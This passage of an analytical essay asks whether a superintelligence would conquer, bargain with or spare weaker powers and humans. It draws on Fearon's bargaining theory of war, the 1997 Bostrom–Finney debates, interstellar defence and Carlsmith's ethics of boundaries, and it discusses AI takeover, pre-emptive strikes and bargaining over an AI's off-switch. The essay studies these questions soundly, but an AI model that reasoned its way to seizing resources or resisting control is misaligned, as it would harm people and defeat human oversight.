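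Yudkowsky's argument also requires at least one superintelligence that wants all the sunlight. He expects one because if a company's AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. He compares powerful AI to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn. A reader offered HexHex, a program for the board game Hex, as a counterexample. Its makers trained it to maximise its chance of winning, and once it is sure to win, it doesn't try to win quickly. They found that penalising long wins either had no effect or made it play worse. HexHex has nothing more to gain once its chance of winning reaches 100%, whereas a maximiser of matter has no such ceiling.

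### When organised matter is worth more intact

The case for leaving a neighbour alone is stronger if conquest would destroy something the conqueror wants and cannot recreate, and information is the obvious candidate. Bishop considered the burning of the Library of Alexandria the greatest crime in history, and thought a superintelligence would at least understand that it could not foresee the consequences of destroying information. He argued that matter and energy are the most available resources, and that the arrangements of atoms and the ways they evolve together are far more important. Finney accepted that conquest might destroy information permanently, but suspected the loss would be trivial compared with what a nanotech power could generate in a few hours. Bostrom found the objection "completely unconvincing".

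Finney compares quantities of information, but no amount of new information can replace a record of what actually happened. A superintelligence that wanted to know the history of life on Earth could not work it out from first principles, so it would have a reason to preserve the evidence until it had made a copy. After that, it could convert the matter to other uses. Information gives a lasting reason to spare its holders only if they are still producing more of it, as a living culture does, and a simulation of them would not do as well.

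Skills and machines that are hard to rebuild protect their owners less than Forste hoped. A conqueror could keep the hardware and replace the programs running on it, so his point about feedstock atoms supports capturing a working computer as much as trading with its owner. If the skill is in the minds themselves, the conqueror must rebuild it, and the case for conquest depends on how long that takes. Suppose trade with a neighbour brings in 10 units a year, while conquest brings in nothing for a thousand years and then 1,000 a year. Conquest overtakes trade about ten years after the rebuilding ends. Losing the skill would therefore deter only an agent that was impatient or could never rebuild it.

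Forste's argument from uncertainty is better. An agent that is unsure what it values could make a mistake by leaving a city standing as well as by converting it. The two mistakes differ because it can convert the city later, but it may never be able to restore it. Suppose converting a planet now is worth 100, and studying it first costs 1 in delay. If there is a probability p that the planet turns out to be worth 1,100 as it is, waiting is worth

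99 + p × (1,100 − 100)

and is better than converting at once if p is above one in a thousand. With plenty of virgin matter to work on in the meantime, the delay costs even less, so a still smaller chance would justify it.

This calculation gives the agent a reason to take organised matter last, but not to spare it forever, because an agent that finishes studying the matter and finds nothing of value will take it. Forste also expected agents with simple values to lose out to those with more complex ones, but he offered no evidence for this, and the Locusts' tiny advantage over the Eudaimonians suggests that complexity makes little difference to the race.

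An online essay from 2026 argues that even a paperclip maximiser would fill the universe with minds. Paperclips cannot defend themselves against unforeseen threats, so a competent maximiser would invest heavily in flexible intelligence. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so one central mind could not respond to distant emergencies in time. The maximiser would have to put capable minds near everything it owned and let each adapt to local conditions, and over time these minds would diverge. Finney made a similar suggestion in 1997, writing that a super-mind might need to give its parts some autonomy.

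If the essay is right, a universe could still contain thinking minds after a conquest. But its author mostly argues that a maximiser would have reason to build new minds to serve it, and treats special care for human life as a separate problem. Existing minds have their own aims, so a maximiser could count them among the threats that the new minds are meant to handle. One reader also worried that minds built to guard paperclips might feel nothing, or live in constant anxiety. A maximiser that expects surprises could still want foreign minds for ideas that its own would miss. But it could consult them without leaving them their planet, because at 100 watts each, eight billion people need only about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

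## Whether a stronger power would attack or bargain

On 27 August 1997, Bostrom wrote that two powers with mature nanotechnology could continue to coexist only under two conditions. First, they must have failed to agree on a merger. Second, either neither power can be confident that it is the stronger, or the stronger has an absolute ethical rule against attacking. He later added a balance of terror to the list.

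Feynman replied that the present world is stable because subduing a smaller power may cost more than the victor gains, a possibility Bostrom had left out. Nanotechnology would make conquest cheaper, but it would make everything else cheaper too, so the spoils would be worth less. Anyone who wanted raw materials could get them from the asteroid belt. Bostrom answered on 28 August that the victor stood to gain half the universe, the gain that later dominated his calculation. He conceded that nuclear weapons would still deter attack in the early stages of nanotechnology. He also thought that a victor could spare any power that accepted a merger and disarm hostile ones without bloodshed.

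Both men compared war with leaving the rival alone. But a power that can threaten war can also demand a larger share and settle for less than everything, so it has reason to attack only if war is better for it than every available deal, not just the status quo.

### Why some deal should beat a war

War destroys things that both sides want, so the political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight. In his model, states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and B wins all of it with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, the war costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B. Fighting is therefore worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. If x is A's share in a peaceful settlement, both sides prefer the settlement to war whenever

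p − c_A < x < p + c_B

Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.9 and each side would lose 0.05 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 0.85 to A and 0.05 to B, so any settlement that gives A between 0.85 and 0.95 is better for both. The range is as wide as the two losses combined, so such a settlement exists whenever fighting causes any loss.

This changes what follows from Bostrom's point about half the universe. A power with a 90% chance of winning would fight rather than let its rival have half, but the rival would give up four-fifths of its half to avoid a fight. Most of that half is still unclaimed when they bargain, so the weaker power would mainly be giving up room to expand.

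Fearon assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can divide the prize. A maximiser that values each star as much as the last meets the second condition, since it is indifferent between half the stars and an even chance of all of them. Hatred doesn't rule out a deal either. If A dislikes B's structures as much as it values its own, it will insist on at least 87.5% of the matter instead of 85%, which B will still accept. An all-or-nothing goal is more dangerous. If A had no use for less than 97% of the matter, no deal would be possible, because B would fight before it let A have more than 95%.

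A very weak party has much less protection in this model. If A is certain to win and the war would use up one part in 10²⁰ of the reachable universe, A should be willing to leave B that much, which is about one star on Bostrom's higher estimate. But B can obtain the star only if A believes that B would fight for it. That threat is hard to believe if B would survive surrender but not war, and credible if surrender also means death, because B then has nothing to lose by fighting. If A can win without any loss, B has nothing to bargain with.

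The philosopher Goldstein (2025) accepts this limit in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies the bargaining model to conflict between people and AI systems. He considers only systems with roughly human-level power. He writes that models of strategy don't apply to humans who step on anthills, because the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power grows.

### How bargaining breaks down

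Evenly matched powers nearly always have a deal available, so Fearon looks for what could stop them from reaching it. One obstacle is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to exaggerate both.

Suppose A has a 0.9 chance of winning but doesn't know what a war would cost B, which could be anything from 0 to 0.1 with equal likelihood. A makes a single final demand. If it asks for 0.9, B always accepts. If it asks for 0.925, B fights whenever war would cost it less than 0.025, which happens a quarter of the time, but A's average result rises to about 0.906. A therefore does better by running the risk. Its best demand depends on what war would cost A itself:

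| Cost of war to A | A's best demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | none |
| 0.05 | 0.925 | 25% |
| 0.01 | 0.945 | 45% |
| 0.001 | 0.9495 | 49.5% |

In every row, there is a deal that both sides prefer to war, yet the chance of war rises as the side making the demand expects smaller losses from fighting. Weapons that let a superintelligence fight with few losses would therefore make bargaining more likely to end in war. Fearon proves that in this game B can't reduce the risk by announcing how large its own losses would be, provided A doesn't choose its demands at random, because B would claim they'd be almost zero whatever its true losses.

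One of his examples is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew its own reformed army far better than the Russians did. It could not use this knowledge to get a better offer, because the Russians had no reason to believe its claims about its strength, and revealing its plan of attack would have helped them defeat Japan.

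Uncertainty can therefore make coexistence less likely, contrary to what Bostrom's list suggests. He thought that two powers might coexist because neither could be confident of being the stronger, which works if uncertainty leaves both doubtful. But if each side would lose 0.05 by going to war, no deal will satisfy both once their estimates of their own chances of victory add up to more than 1.1, as they do if each puts its chances at 60%.

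Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between AI systems and people. Nobody can translate an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war, and there is no record of earlier wars between AIs and people. The two sides may also interpret evidence differently, and many people may assume a machine could never be a serious opponent.

Bargaining may also fail because the sides cannot trust each other's promises. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A has a 0.95 chance of winning if it strikes first and a 0.8 chance if B does. With the same costs as before, A will give up a surprise attack only for a share above 0.90, and B only if A's share is below 0.85. No split meets both conditions, even though both sides would prefer a peaceful split to war. This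 happens whenever the advantage of striking first is greater than the combined cost of war.

Fearon doubts that the advantage has often been so large, since even in July 1914 leaders did not reason this way. Future weapons might make it larger. Bostrom argued that even if nanotechnology developed slowly, at some point a small advance would bring an enormous military gain. A power that reached that point first might be able to disarm its rival with a single strike.

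That prospect also gives the other side a reason to attack before it falls behind. Suppose A and B now have even chances of winning a war, but A's chance will rise to 0.9 next year and stay there. Both discount the future at 1% a year, the prize is worth 100 over all future years, and fighting reduces B's payoff by 5. If B attacks now, it can expect 50 − 5 = 45. If it waits, A will be strong enough to demand 95% of the prize from next year on, so B will get only about 6 in total, even if A lets it have everything this year. A would promise to demand less later, but B has no reason to believe it.

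In this case B attacks to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once A is stronger, not because it expects A to invade. Fearon notes that A could sometimes prevent the war by giving away or limiting its new strength. A gradual shift is also easier to manage, because the sides can adjust the terms as they go. Goldstein fears that AI capabilities will grow in sudden jumps, especially if AI systems start to improve themselves. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that states face a similar danger, with a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops a superintelligence.

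Sometimes a concession makes the side that receives it stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because the Finns believed that Stalin would use them to press for more. Matter raises the same problem, since a power can turn each star it gains into more probes or weapons. But matter can be handed over in small amounts. Fearon found that this kind of dispute leads to war only if the smallest possible concession causes a large jump in the other side's chances of winning a war, and a single asteroid would seldom do that. A bargain over an AI system's off-switch would be harder, because whoever controls the switch gains a lot of power at once. Goldstein also sees no obvious compromise on a system's right to improve itself, since even a limited right would shift power.

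Some prizes, such as a throne, seem impossible to divide. Fearon thinks this rarely explains a war by itself, because rivals can pay each other, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have reportedly done with construction contracts. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that such cases are commitment problems. A lottery with the same odds as the war would spare both sides the fighting, but the loser might refuse to accept the result. Maximisers competing over galaxies could easily divide them, but would still have difficulty committing to the division.

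### What a superintelligence could repair

A human leader cannot prove what he will do in ten years, but a superintelligence that runs as software might let a rival inspect its code, or alter its own goals so that it will keep an agreement after it has grown stronger. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AI systems might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't, and lists negotiations over norms for settling space as one possible use. Two such systems might, for example, agree to be bound by the result of a simulated war, or of a real war fought over 1% of the disputed matter.

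If this worked, it would remove the worst of the failures described above. The rising power in the preventive-war example could bind itself to ask for no more than half in later years, so its rival would have no reason to attack. Rivals could also build their probes jointly, so neither would have to trust the other's account of what was on board.

But a power that reads a rival's code may not know whether the same code runs on all the rival's machines, including hidden ones. Disclosure can also reveal weaknesses, which is the problem Japan faced in 1904. A power with a secret weapon that works only as a surprise would lose its advantage by proving that the weapon exists. An information gap wide enough to make two powers fight may therefore also stop them from agreeing to exchange information.

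The ability to make binding commitments can also cause wars. In the first example, A might bind itself to refuse any share below 0.94 before it learns what B is doing, while B binds itself to fight if A's share goes above 0.86. Each demand lies within the range of deals that both prefer to war, but together they guarantee war. Two superintelligences might see this danger and agree on a procedure before either commits, but whether they would do so in time depends on how much each could gain by committing first.

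People would benefit less, since they could not read a superintelligence's code well enough to be sure of it, and could not rewrite their own minds to make a promise binding. Goldstein adds that the two sides may lack the shared conventions, or focal points, that keep human wars limited. Armies spare cities partly because they have cities of their own to lose, but an AI system may have no civilians, and its data centres may be inside human cities. He gives the example of a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits the war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side does better by showing restraint only if the other is more likely than not to do the same.

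His remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, giving AI systems property rights, and perhaps giving them their own territory, such as Antarctica. All of them assume an opponent that people can still hurt or help. They might be a good start towards peace with a system of human-level power, but there is no reason to expect the arrangement to survive the arrival of a much stronger one unless the system has bound itself by then.

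The balance of terror needs less trust than any of these, because it relies on the harm war would do. If A would lose more in a war than its chance of winning is worth, A prefers even a tiny share to fighting. But this protects B only if enough of B's weapons would survive a first strike. A superintelligence might find and disable them all on a single planet, but this would be much harder if B's probes had already left for a thousand different stars.

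### Attack and defence between the stars

In a 2018 Nautilus article, the philosopher Torres argues that spreading through space would make war more likely. On this view, settlers on different worlds would grow apart, through evolution and technology that alters their bodies and minds, until they could barely understand one another. A colony that did not understand its neighbours would arm itself in case they were hostile. The neighbours would see its weapons as a threat and arm themselves too.

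On Earth, governments can interrupt such a spiral, but Torres doubts that a government could do so across space. A signal sent from Earth in 2018 would reach the star Gliese 581 in 2038, and police travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years. Torres also doubts that deterrence could replace government. Among billions of civilisations, a victim might not know who had attacked it, or the attack might have destroyed its means of striking back. A peaceful civilisation that feared a future attack would then have a reason to strike first.

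In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković replies that aggression comes from natural selection, so minds that have left biology behind would probably be more peaceful. This is his weaker argument, because two maximisers can compete for the same matter without an inherited taste for violence, just as the states in Fearon's account go to war without one.

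Ćirković's argument about logistics is stronger. An interstellar expedition would arrive after a long journey, far from its supplies, and face an enemy that knew the system and could concentrate its forces. He thinks the defender's advantage would be orders of magnitude unless the attacker had much better technology. A desperate defender could also destroy everything in the system except the star, leaving little to plunder. And even if colonists had occupied 99% of the Galaxy's stars, billions of stars would remain undefended.

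Hanson's 2008 model gives the defender a similar advantage, because it assumes rather than derives that a developed oasis takes few resources to hold. Suppose a star system is worth 100 units of resources, and an attacker must use 50 units to overcome each unit its owner puts into defence. If the owner puts in three units, an attacker would need 150, more than the system is worth. Even an unscrupulous maximiser with insatiable goals would then send its probes only to empty systems, and would stop expanding when none were left. If the attacker had to use only as much as the defender, the owner would have to use up the whole system to protect it.

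Being able to repel invaders with few resources doesn't protect a colony from an enemy that only wants to destroy it. Hanson accepts that long-distance weapons might destroy an oasis without using more resources than the attacker could spare, though he thinks they probably couldn't capture the resources there. Launchers like those that Armstrong and Sandberg describe could fire projectiles as well as probes. A one-tonne projectile at 99% of light speed would carry as much energy as about 130,000 megatons of TNT. If it were launched from 100 light-years away, the light from the launch would reach the colony only about a year before the projectile did.

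Torres's fearful civilisation has a use for such a weapon even if it gains no matter. Ćirković's argument about plunder doesn't address attacks motivated by fear. He does give a good answer to the extreme case, a weapon that destroys whole galaxies. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take more energy than 3,000 Suns would release if converted entirely into energy, and it would last tens of millions of years. But an attacker could kill a colony with far less energy.

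The attacker might even gain matter. If the bombardment killed the colonists and left the star, ordinary settlers could follow soon after and treat the system as empty. Hanson's assumption therefore depends on colonies being hard to kill. He suggests that they might hide, and that distant targets could evade weapons by moving unpredictably. A million small habitats could dodge this way, though a planet couldn't. A superintelligence that needed no planets could spread itself thinly from the start, and its survivors could strike back or rebuild before a distant enemy could exploit the damage.

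If so, conquest is most likely early on, while the rivals still share one planet and a single attack could disarm one of them. Once both have sent out probes, neither can catch all of the other's. The stronger side may therefore have only a short time to win everything, which is another shift of power that leads to preventive attack. Good defences between the stars would make the later universe more peaceful, but they would also raise the value of striking before anyone leaves. An agreement to divide space could remove that motive, if both sides could verify it.

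### The American monopoly after 1945

The United States had such a chance from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. On the Extropians list in September 1997, Hal Finney used this case against the argument for a pre-emptive strike. He admitted that leaving the Soviet Union alone had led to the Cold War and to decades of suffering under Soviet rule. But he thought an attack might well have turned the United States into a feared tyrant that used the bomb repeatedly, and the Soviet Union eventually collapsed without being attacked. A nanotech power that began by destroying everyone else might likewise become too paranoid to live with itself.

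Bostrom replied on 5 September that the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell had both favoured a pre-emptive strike. He wasn't sure what would have been best, even with hindsight. The world might have avoided a third world war by "sheer luck", and forty years of good behaviour might have followed an early American victory. But he found it interesting that the strike never happened, and wrote that perhaps it won't happen next time either, even if holding back predictably ends the world.

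The case shows that a power can have a temporary monopoly on a decisive weapon, face a hostile rival that will soon catch up, and still not attack. Anyone who thinks a strategic advantage always leads to conquest has to explain it. It is weaker evidence about whether restraint was wise, because one good outcome is compatible with a high risk of a bad one.

This case also differs from Bostrom's scenario in ways that made restraint easier. The Soviet Union was vast, and attacking it would have meant a long and uncertain war. Victory would not have given the United States control of galaxies, and American leaders had political and moral reasons to refuse. A superintelligence that had no such reasons and was nearly certain to win would face a different choice. Other history gives less reason to expect restraint. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the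 great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon himself thinks that fear of a rising rival usually contributes to a war without being enough to cause it.

Bostrom and Finney disagreed more about the history than about the remedy. Finney hoped that a first power would work with its equals, because dealing with competitors would make it more flexible. Bostrom thought that a dominant coalition could include every state willing to cooperate, and would disband the armed forces of the rest without killing their people. If diversity was useful, he thought, the coalition could design it in afterwards without having to "give up half of the universe".

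### Caution towards unknown powers

The discussion so far has assumed that the stronger power knows who its rivals are. But even a superintelligence that had defeated everyone on Earth could not be sure that it was the strongest power in the universe, or that nobody would object to what it did next.

In the draft manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that advanced agents may already have norms that apply to newcomers. He calls these agents the "cosmic host" and says their norms might come from their preferences or agreements. If the host exists, people may have both moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that becomes a "good cosmic citizen". Bostrom compares insisting on human norms at all costs to the arrogance of a person who always demands their own way.

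The prudential reason could restrain even a maximiser with no ethics. Suppose it can seize a neighbouring planet that would add 3 × 10⁻²⁶ to its expected share of the universe, but a stronger power might punish the seizure by taking everything it has. The maximiser should leave the planet alone if it thinks the chance of punishment is greater than 3 in 10²⁶. The same fear protects an equal rival much less. If conquest would double the maximiser's holdings, it should attack unless it thinks the chance of punishment is above one half.

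Such tiny probabilities can support almost any conclusion. An unknown power might punish those who fail to stop a dangerous neighbour, or might respect only strength. A superintelligence would need some reason to think one set of norms more likely than another before it could draw any guidance from the idea. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea relies on assumptions about what advanced AI systems would want, whether aliens are rational and expansionist, and whether AIs and aliens would come to think alike, all of which need better support.

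This kind of caution is also a poor argument against expansion. Ćirković points out that if humans stay at home, they leave the universe's resources to any other species that spreads, whatever its values. A superintelligence that feared strong neighbours would have a similar reason to gather matter before it met them, though it might do so quietly and avoid systems with any sign of an owner. Bostrom advised securing resources and later placing them under the control of cosmic norms in earlier notes. A newcomer that followed this advice could take as much untouched matter as it could reach, but could not count on deciding alone what to build with it.

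## Whether ethics would hold a superintelligence back

In his 1997 message, Bostrom set aside two kinds of reason for leaving organised matter alone, strategic and ethical. An agent that spares its neighbours for a strategic reason such as fear will stop once it is sure that nobody can punish it. Only ethical reasons could protect a neighbour that has no weapons or allies and nothing to sell.

### Two forms of restraint

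An agent might hold back because of what it values. If it cares whether others survive or stay free, it already places a high value on the matter that supports them. In the earlier table, the agent gained 84 by taking a weakly defended piece that was worth 10 to it. If it also values the survival of the people living there at 1,000, the piece's current value rises to 1,010 and the gain from taking it falls to −916. The agent then leaves the piece alone, as it would its own best work, because it already values what is there more than what would replace it.

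A superintelligence might accept a side constraint, a rule that forbids an act even when the act would bring about more of what the superintelligence values. If the rule forbade taking matter from whoever holds it, the superintelligence wouldn't weigh the holder's use of that matter against other uses.

The difference matters when taking from one holder would protect many others. Suppose debris is about to hit ten inhabited planets, and the agent can stop it only by using up a small world whose people have done nothing wrong and refuse to leave. An agent that values each population's survival at 1,000 would take the small world, because it would lose 1,000 and save 10,000. An agent with a side constraint against taking would leave the small world alone, even though the populations of the ten planets would die.

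Most people's constraints also depend on who causes the danger. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares two cases. You may kill five people who break into your house to kill you, if you have to. But you may not run over five people in the road to reach a hospital, even if you are dying. Under a rule like this, the agent could seize the small world if its people had launched the debris.

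Each form of restraint is incomplete. An agent that values only people's survival can keep them alive and still take everything they have. In September 1997, Hal Finney mentioned a suggestion by Bostrom that a nanotech power might upload everyone, willing or not, into a virtual world whose physics would stop them from hurting each other. The power could then use the planet for something else, having conquered people without killing them.

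The effect of a side constraint depends on its wording. On Carlsmith's reading, Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a constrained AI to pursue the "nearest unblocked neighbor" of whatever the rule forbids. A rule against touching the Earth, for example, would let an agent surround the Sun with solar collectors and freeze everything on the planet. The rule must therefore specify whether people own the sunlight as well as the ground, and Carlsmith admits that nobody has a settled account of when something becomes someone's property.

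### The debate of September 1997

On 3 September, Bostrom proposed as a consensus that eliminating competitors is advantageous "in the absence of ethical motives". The claim covers only powers without such motives, so it could be true even if every power had them and never attacked anyone.

Damien Sullivan answered Bostrom the next day, rejecting all four of his points and calling this one "Unproven". Even if the game theory was sound, he wrote, the first power might not follow it, because people follow their own emotional morality. He pointed out that the Third World had survived beside much stronger countries, and asked sarcastically whether the rich wouldn't benefit from clearing out its people and taking the land. He also expected a human ruler to want company, and thought his own friends would be appalled if he exterminated the rest of humanity.

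Sullivan's example describes people who have ethics, so it doesn't refute a claim about powers without ethics. It is only weak evidence against expecting human powers to act on the incentive to conquer, because invading a poor country takes money and lives, and stronger states conquered weaker ones for centuries when they thought it worthwhile.

Finney agreed with Bostrom about the incentive but suspected a mistake in the reasoning. He wrote to Bostrom and the list that ethics may reflect long experience of the consequences of our actions. If most ethical systems condemn pre-emptive attacks, he suggested, such attacks may turn out badly for reasons that a calculation leaves out. The first reason he considered was resentment among the survivors, but he granted that a nanotech attack might leave none.

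Finney also suggested that someone who does one evil thing becomes more likely to do another, and that a power paranoid enough to exterminate everyone else would go on looking for enemies. It might imagine them among the stars or find them in any part of itself that seemed too independent. It would want to spread quickly so that it would be strong when it met aliens, but it would also want to keep every distant part obedient. Finney thought it might manage both by adopting a rigid, simple mentality that it could copy reliably, and would end as a "nearly mindless plague". He called this "a pretty fuzzy argument".

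In his reply of 5 September, Bostrom denied that traditional ethics contained so much wisdom, since it had developed in very different circumstances and included rules against eating pork and using condoms. Mark Grant replied that such rules may have made sense in their time. He argued that a small community in hostile surroundings gained by having more children, and said he had read that the dietary laws probably prevented disease. Grant's examples support Finney by suggesting that moral rules reflect real experience, but they also support Bostrom, because a rule that worked for a small ancient community may be useless once circumstances change.

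Bostrom agreed that Finney's plague would be very bad, and saw it as another reason to keep totalitarian states from getting into a position to strike first. He thought independent modules inside a superintelligence, or cultural differences arranged in society, could provide the diversity that Finney hoped to get from rivals.

Designed diversity may not fully replace independent competitors. A power can design modules that use different methods, but it will probably give them aims it already approves of. An independent competitor might notice that the aims themselves are mistaken, but a power that has removed all its competitors loses this check.

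Bostrom also mentioned Eric Drexler's worry that a state might replace its people with obedient AIs. Sullivan told Bostrom that this was ridiculous except for a lone dictator or a small cabal, because even totalitarian rulers have strong ties to a large part of their population. He found it more plausible that a state would replace another country's people. He would rather use the new technology to deliver wealth directly to the subjects of hostile states than force those states to disarm.

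Most of these restraints rely on human psychology. A superintelligence may have no friends who would be appalled and no need for company. Finney's argument about character also assumes that committing an atrocity changes whoever commits it, which is less likely for a machine that keeps its goals fixed. Such a machine also would not have to become simple to stay uniform, since it can check a copy of a very complicated mind almost as reliably as a copy of a simple one.

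### Whether intelligence brings ethics

Under the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so nobody can infer an agent's ethics from its intelligence alone. The thesis therefore gives little reassurance that ethics would hold a superintelligence back. It leaves open which goals are likely, and a superintelligence could still be very ethical.

Bostrom (1998) made a similar distinction in a message to Yudkowsky, more than a decade before he published the thesis. He thought a superintelligence could work out whatever moral system people have, even an unwritten one, and understand how they meant it to apply, but that its makers would still have to give it a strong desire to live by that system. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if they got it wrong. He imagined a machine with too rigid a definition of "human" that kept people alive for trillions of years and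 never let them change. Bostrom proposed a clause that would let humans or their descendants overrule the other rules by democratic decision.

Some philosophers think a superintelligence might become ethical without anyone giving it the desire to be. Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues for this from premises that Bostrom mostly accepts. He starts from the difficulty of stating a goal exactly. An AI told to maximise paperclips needs to know whether staples count, whether a paperclip may be 20 nanometres long, and whether an object is still a paperclip if it can never clip anything because the AI has turned all the paper and people into more paperclips. Programmers cannot answer every such question in advance, so the AI must learn what its final goal is.

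Petersen argues that an AI could correct its own goal, despite a problem he calls Hume's dilemma, after the philosopher David Hume. If the AI corrects its goal by some standard, then meeting that standard was already its real goal, and if it uses no standard, the change is arbitrary. Petersen answers that overall coherence can serve as the standard. The AI adjusts its beliefs and possible goals until they support one another, without treating any of them as beyond revision.

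Coherence must also hold over time, so a coherent agent must treat its future selves as partners in one plan. Petersen borrows a character called Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. To save a little on anaesthetic, she books a painful operation for a Tuesday. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital.

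For software that can split and copy itself, no sharp line divides a future self from a separate successor. Petersen thinks no sharp line divides the AI from the people who built it either. An AI that was still working out what "paperclip" meant would then ask why its designers wanted paperclips, and would make useful ones. The designers' goals are not sharply separated from everyone else's, so the AI would end up looking for coherence among the goals of all creatures. Petersen thinks this search plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

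The backward step looks weakest. An agent can know what its makers wanted without wanting it too. People who learn that natural selection shaped their desires to promote reproduction can still use contraception without being incoherent. The lack of a sharp line between two minds also doesn't show that they deserve equal concern, because an agent could care gradually less about minds that are less closely connected to it. Petersen himself cites Allan Gibbard's objection that a perfectly coherent Caligula might want to maximise suffering.

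Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, because his claims are less plausible together than individually. Six independent steps, each 82% likely, would give the same figure. He also makes an exception for goals simple enough to state exactly, such as producing the most objects of a given alloy, shape and size. A maximiser with a precisely specified valued structure would fall under that exception, and he concedes that we would then "still be in serious trouble".

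A superintelligence could also try to do right and fail. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Better Futures* (2025), a series written partly with Fin Moorhouse, that only a narrow range of possible futures would be close to the best, and that future people are unlikely to home in on one of them. The series allows that AI systems might converge on the correct moral view, or that the few who hold it might trade and compromise with everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave aside outcomes reached by force because they see no reason to expect people with correct moral views to be more likely to win. The same would be true of superintelligences, so one ethical agent among several powers would not by itself prevent conquest.

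### When ethics favours taking

If the best futures are rare, almost everyone who controls resources is using them badly by an impartial standard. MacAskill suggests that the gap between today's world and the utopia most people imagine may be very small compared with the gap between that utopia and the best futures we could reach. An agent that wants only to maximise total welfare could therefore see a peaceful, contented planet as almost as wasteful as bare rock. Bostrom's argument about maximisers applies to such an agent even though its aim is benevolent.

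Carlsmith argues that a utilitarian agent, which tries to produce as much welfare as possible, would in theory replace everybody with whatever arrangement of matter produces pleasure most efficiently, given enough power. Bostrom's figures show how strong the temptation would be. His lower bound of 10⁵⁸ emulated lives, spread over 10²⁰ stars, comes to 10³⁸ per star. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, enough for some 4.5 × 10²⁸ of those lives, or more than five billion billion for each person now alive.

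Numbers of this size can also override a side constraint that gives way when enough is at stake. Suppose a rule lets the agent kill one person only to save at least a million. The rule would rarely permit killing in ordinary emergencies, but it may not protect anyone from an agent that can create lives on a cosmic scale and counts each one as a life saved. The lives that Earth's sunlight could support exceed the threshold more than a trillion times over. The rule still holds if only people who already exist can count as saved.

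MacAskill doesn't recommend such conquests. He writes about how to bring about good outcomes, but doesn't claim that people should do so by any means available. Carlsmith goes further and argues that utilitarians often forget a part of human ethics he calls niceness, which includes giving some weight to what others want just because they want it. He doesn't think an agent should adopt everyone's preferences as its own, since some people are sadists. But if the inhabitants of a planet don't want to die, that alone is a reason not to kill them, even if one sees no value in the way they live.

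Carlsmith adds the liberal idea of boundaries, which holds that what people do with their own bodies, homes and property is largely their own business. He imagines a group of law-abiding, kind humans whose main wish is to fill their garages with paperclips. A liberal society would treat them like stamp collectors. He doesn't think their odd values would justify confiscating the garages, even if someone else could make much better use of the space.

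The example becomes harder if the paperclip lovers grow rich by honest work and come to control most of the future's resources. Carlsmith thinks it would be a catastrophic waste to turn nearly everything within reach into paperclips, even if everyone else kept a large and secure home. But he distinguishes this from murder and theft. Competing for galaxies that nobody holds is like racing another country to uninhabited land, whereas taking matter from its holders is aggression.

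On this view, the difference between virgin and organised matter is basic, and an agent with such an ethic could expand but refuse to conquer. Carlsmith applies the view to a case from Yudkowsky, who asked the interviewer Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped inside an alien civilisation's computer. If the aliens peacefully made paperclips and nobody suffered, Carlsmith thinks Fridman should mostly leave them alone. Fridman might escape to another planet, but he shouldn't convert their factories.

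Carlsmith accepts that outsiders may cross boundaries to stop genocide or child abuse, and he extends this to stopping people who torture digital minds on their own computers. A superintelligence with this ethic would still conquer some worlds and have to judge which ones. If it counted ordinary unhappiness as a reason to intervene, the exception could apply so widely that boundaries would no longer restrain it.

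Carlsmith doesn't expect most agents to converge on such an ethic, and he denies that it is neutral between values. He also thinks it may not be enough, because everyone could respect property and the law while love, joy and even consciousness disappeared. An agent that wants those things to last would have to build them somewhere, which gives it an ethical reason to expand.

### What it costs to leave others alone

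In 1998, Bostrom defended building kindness to humans into a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky answered that it would be immoral to guarantee it. Bostrom replied that a few humans who refused to upload might be inefficient, but that the universe had enough resources for them. "Let's be generous," he wrote. He thought people should protect themselves even if this were slightly immoral, because nobody could ask them to engineer their own martyrdom. He also called generosity a form of moral insurance, in case human life turned out to have great value after all. This last argument would appeal only to an agent that wants to be morally right, so it would not influence a paperclip maximiser.

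The premium depends on what the agent spares and where. The table uses Bostrom's higher estimate of 10²⁰ reachable stars and Toby Ord's figure, cited by Carlsmith, of about twenty billion reachable galaxies. For delays, it uses the earlier result that each year of delay shrinks the reachable volume by a fraction of about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

| What the agent leaves alone | What it gives up | Share of everything within reach |
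|---|---|---|
| The sunlight that falls on Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of one star's output | about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
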